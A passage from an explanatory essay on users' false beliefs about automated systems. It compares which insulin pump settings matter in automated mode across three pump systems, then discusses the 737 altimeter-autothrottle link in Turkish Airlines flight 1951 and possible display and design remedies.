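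The main settings are the basal rate (the background dose in units of insulin per hour), the carbohydrate ratio (how many grams of carbohydrate one unit covers), the correction factor (how much one unit lowers glucose), the duration of insulin action (how long the pump counts a dose as still working) and the target glucose level. Some stop affecting the dose in automated mode. The table covers three systems as originally released. Software updates can change these rules, so users should check the manual for their own version.

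| Setting | Tandem Control-IQ | Medtronic MiniMed 780G | Omnipod 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basal rate | Changes automated dosing | No effect in normal automated mode | Used for the first estimate and when sensor readings are missing |
| Carbohydrate ratio | Changes meal doses | Changes meal doses | Changes meal doses |
| Correction factor | Changes automated dosing | No effect in automated mode | Changes only doses the user requests |
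| Duration of insulin action | Fixed at five hours | Changes automated dosing | Changes only doses the user requests |
| Target | Fixed, apart from sleep and exercise modes | User chooses from three levels | User chooses from a range |

A person who moves from Control-IQ to the MiniMed 780G could therefore keep adjusting the basal rate after it has stopped affecting automated doses. Someone moving the other way might leave it alone when it needs adjusting. In 2019, Messer and colleagues published the CARES framework, which addresses this problem by helping clinicians teach patients about these systems. For each system, the clinician learns how it calculates doses, which settings the user can adjust, when it returns to manual mode, what to teach the user, and how its sensor and data sharing work.

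Changing the basal rate is more dangerous than changing a setting that never does anything, because the new rate takes effect when the pump returns to manual mode. Suppose a MiniMed user has high glucose overnight and raises the basal rate from 0.8 to 1.1 units per hour. The change has no effect while the pump is in automated mode, and the user forgets about it. Weeks later, the sensor fails and the pump spends eight hours in manual mode, delivering 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 extra units of insulin. If one unit lowers that person's glucose by 50 mg/dL, the extra insulin could lower it by about 120 mg/dL, enough to turn a normal level into a medical emergency.

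A better label for the basal rate would therefore be "no effect in automated mode; sets your dose in manual mode"; "not used" would be wrong. Hiding the setting during automated mode would prevent pointless adjustments but make it harder for users to check the dose they will receive when automation stops. The pump could instead prompt users to confirm the basal rate each time it switches to manual mode.

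The table shows that users can make useless adjustments but not how many do. Pump records could help, since they contain the time of each change and the pump's mode. A researcher could count how often people changed the basal rate in automated mode and how often they changed it back when their glucose didn't respond. The records wouldn't show why someone made a change, and a well-informed user might have been preparing for manual mode. A short on-screen question about what the user expected to happen would distinguish these users from those who thought the change would affect automated mode.

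### Why accident reports can't show how common a belief is

Pump records cover ordinary days as well as bad ones, whereas accident investigators see only the cases that ended badly. Suppose 90% of 737 crews believed that the autothrottle followed the active autopilot's altimeter, and that this belief had no effect on safety. Investigators would still expect to find it in 90% of the crews that crashed. To measure its effect, they would have to compare crews who held the belief with crews who didn't, among those who met the same fault:

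$$\text{relative risk} = \frac{P(\text{crash} \mid \text{fault, false belief})}{P(\text{crash} \mid \text{fault, correct belief})}$$

Nobody can calculate this ratio for flight 1951. Boeing's records contain 12 reports from 1999 to July 2009 in which a false height triggered retard flare mode, but they don't include what the crews believed. If nearly all the crews had learned from the same manuals, there was no group with the correct belief to compare them with.

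The Dutch Safety Board found 148 false height readings on the accident aircraft in 1,143 flights over ten months, or about one for every eight flights. Pilots had reported only a few of them. They couldn't see some because the display doesn't show heights above 2,500 feet, and others may have had no noticeable effect. The crews who had seen the autothrottle reduce thrust too early on this aircraft didn't write it down, because they couldn't reproduce the problem on the ground or it didn't return on the next flight.

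Boeing estimated 456 cases in 2008, across all its 737s of this generation, in which one altimeter gave a false height without a warning. A single aircraft with 148 cases in ten months would account for a large share of that total. This aircraft may have been unusually faulty, the estimate may have been too low, or the two counts may have used different definitions. A manufacturer that relies on pilots' reports will undercount faults that pilots don't recognise, and pilots who don't know what an input affects are less likely to recognise its faults.

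The 737's manuals and wiring prove that a careful pilot could form a false belief about the autothrottle, and the flight recorder from flight 1951 shows that the left altimeter's reading reduced the thrust. It is less certain what the pilots believed, because all three died and none had mentioned the connection between the altimeter and the thrust aloud. Dekker acknowledges that evidence about what people did can never fully explain why they did it, and he offers his account as the most plausible one.

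### Would a better display have saved flight 1951?

A display like the one proposed for the airport advisor could have included a row for the left altimeter. After the first horn, the row might have read, "Left radio height −8 feet. No effect on thrust now. Reduces engines to idle on approach." The crew would have had about nine minutes to realize that the altimeter affected the autothrottle before the approach became busy. This is the strongest case for such a display, because the captain was already talking about the altimeter and lacked only the fact the display would have supplied.

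A message that appeared only when the thrust fell would have been less promising. It would have competed with the checklist and the radio for the crew's attention, and they had already missed "RETARD", the raised nose and a flashing amber frame. The Dutch Safety Board recommended that Boeing and the regulators assess an audible low-speed warning, which pilots can notice without looking at the right part of the screen. Pilots wouldn't learn anything about the altimeter from such a warning, but it could work even if their beliefs were wrong.

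Engineers could also remove the need for pilots to know about the connection by having the autothrottle compare the two altimeters. In this accident, it would have compared −8 feet on the left with nearly 2,000 feet on the right. Dekker criticises Boeing for responding to the accident with advice to monitor the instruments carefully, because a single faulty altimeter could still reduce the thrust. But the Dutch Safety Board found that software with a comparison had not completely eliminated the unwanted mode, so pilots would still have needed a way to recognise it.

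None of these remedies was in the cockpit, and investigators can't rerun the flight with one added, but simulator trials could come closer. Experimenters could give crews the same false height, late turn towards the runway and training duties, and vary whether they saw the altimeter row, heard a low-speed warning or had neither. The crews would have to be unaware that the test concerned altimeters, because pilots who expect a fault will look for one.
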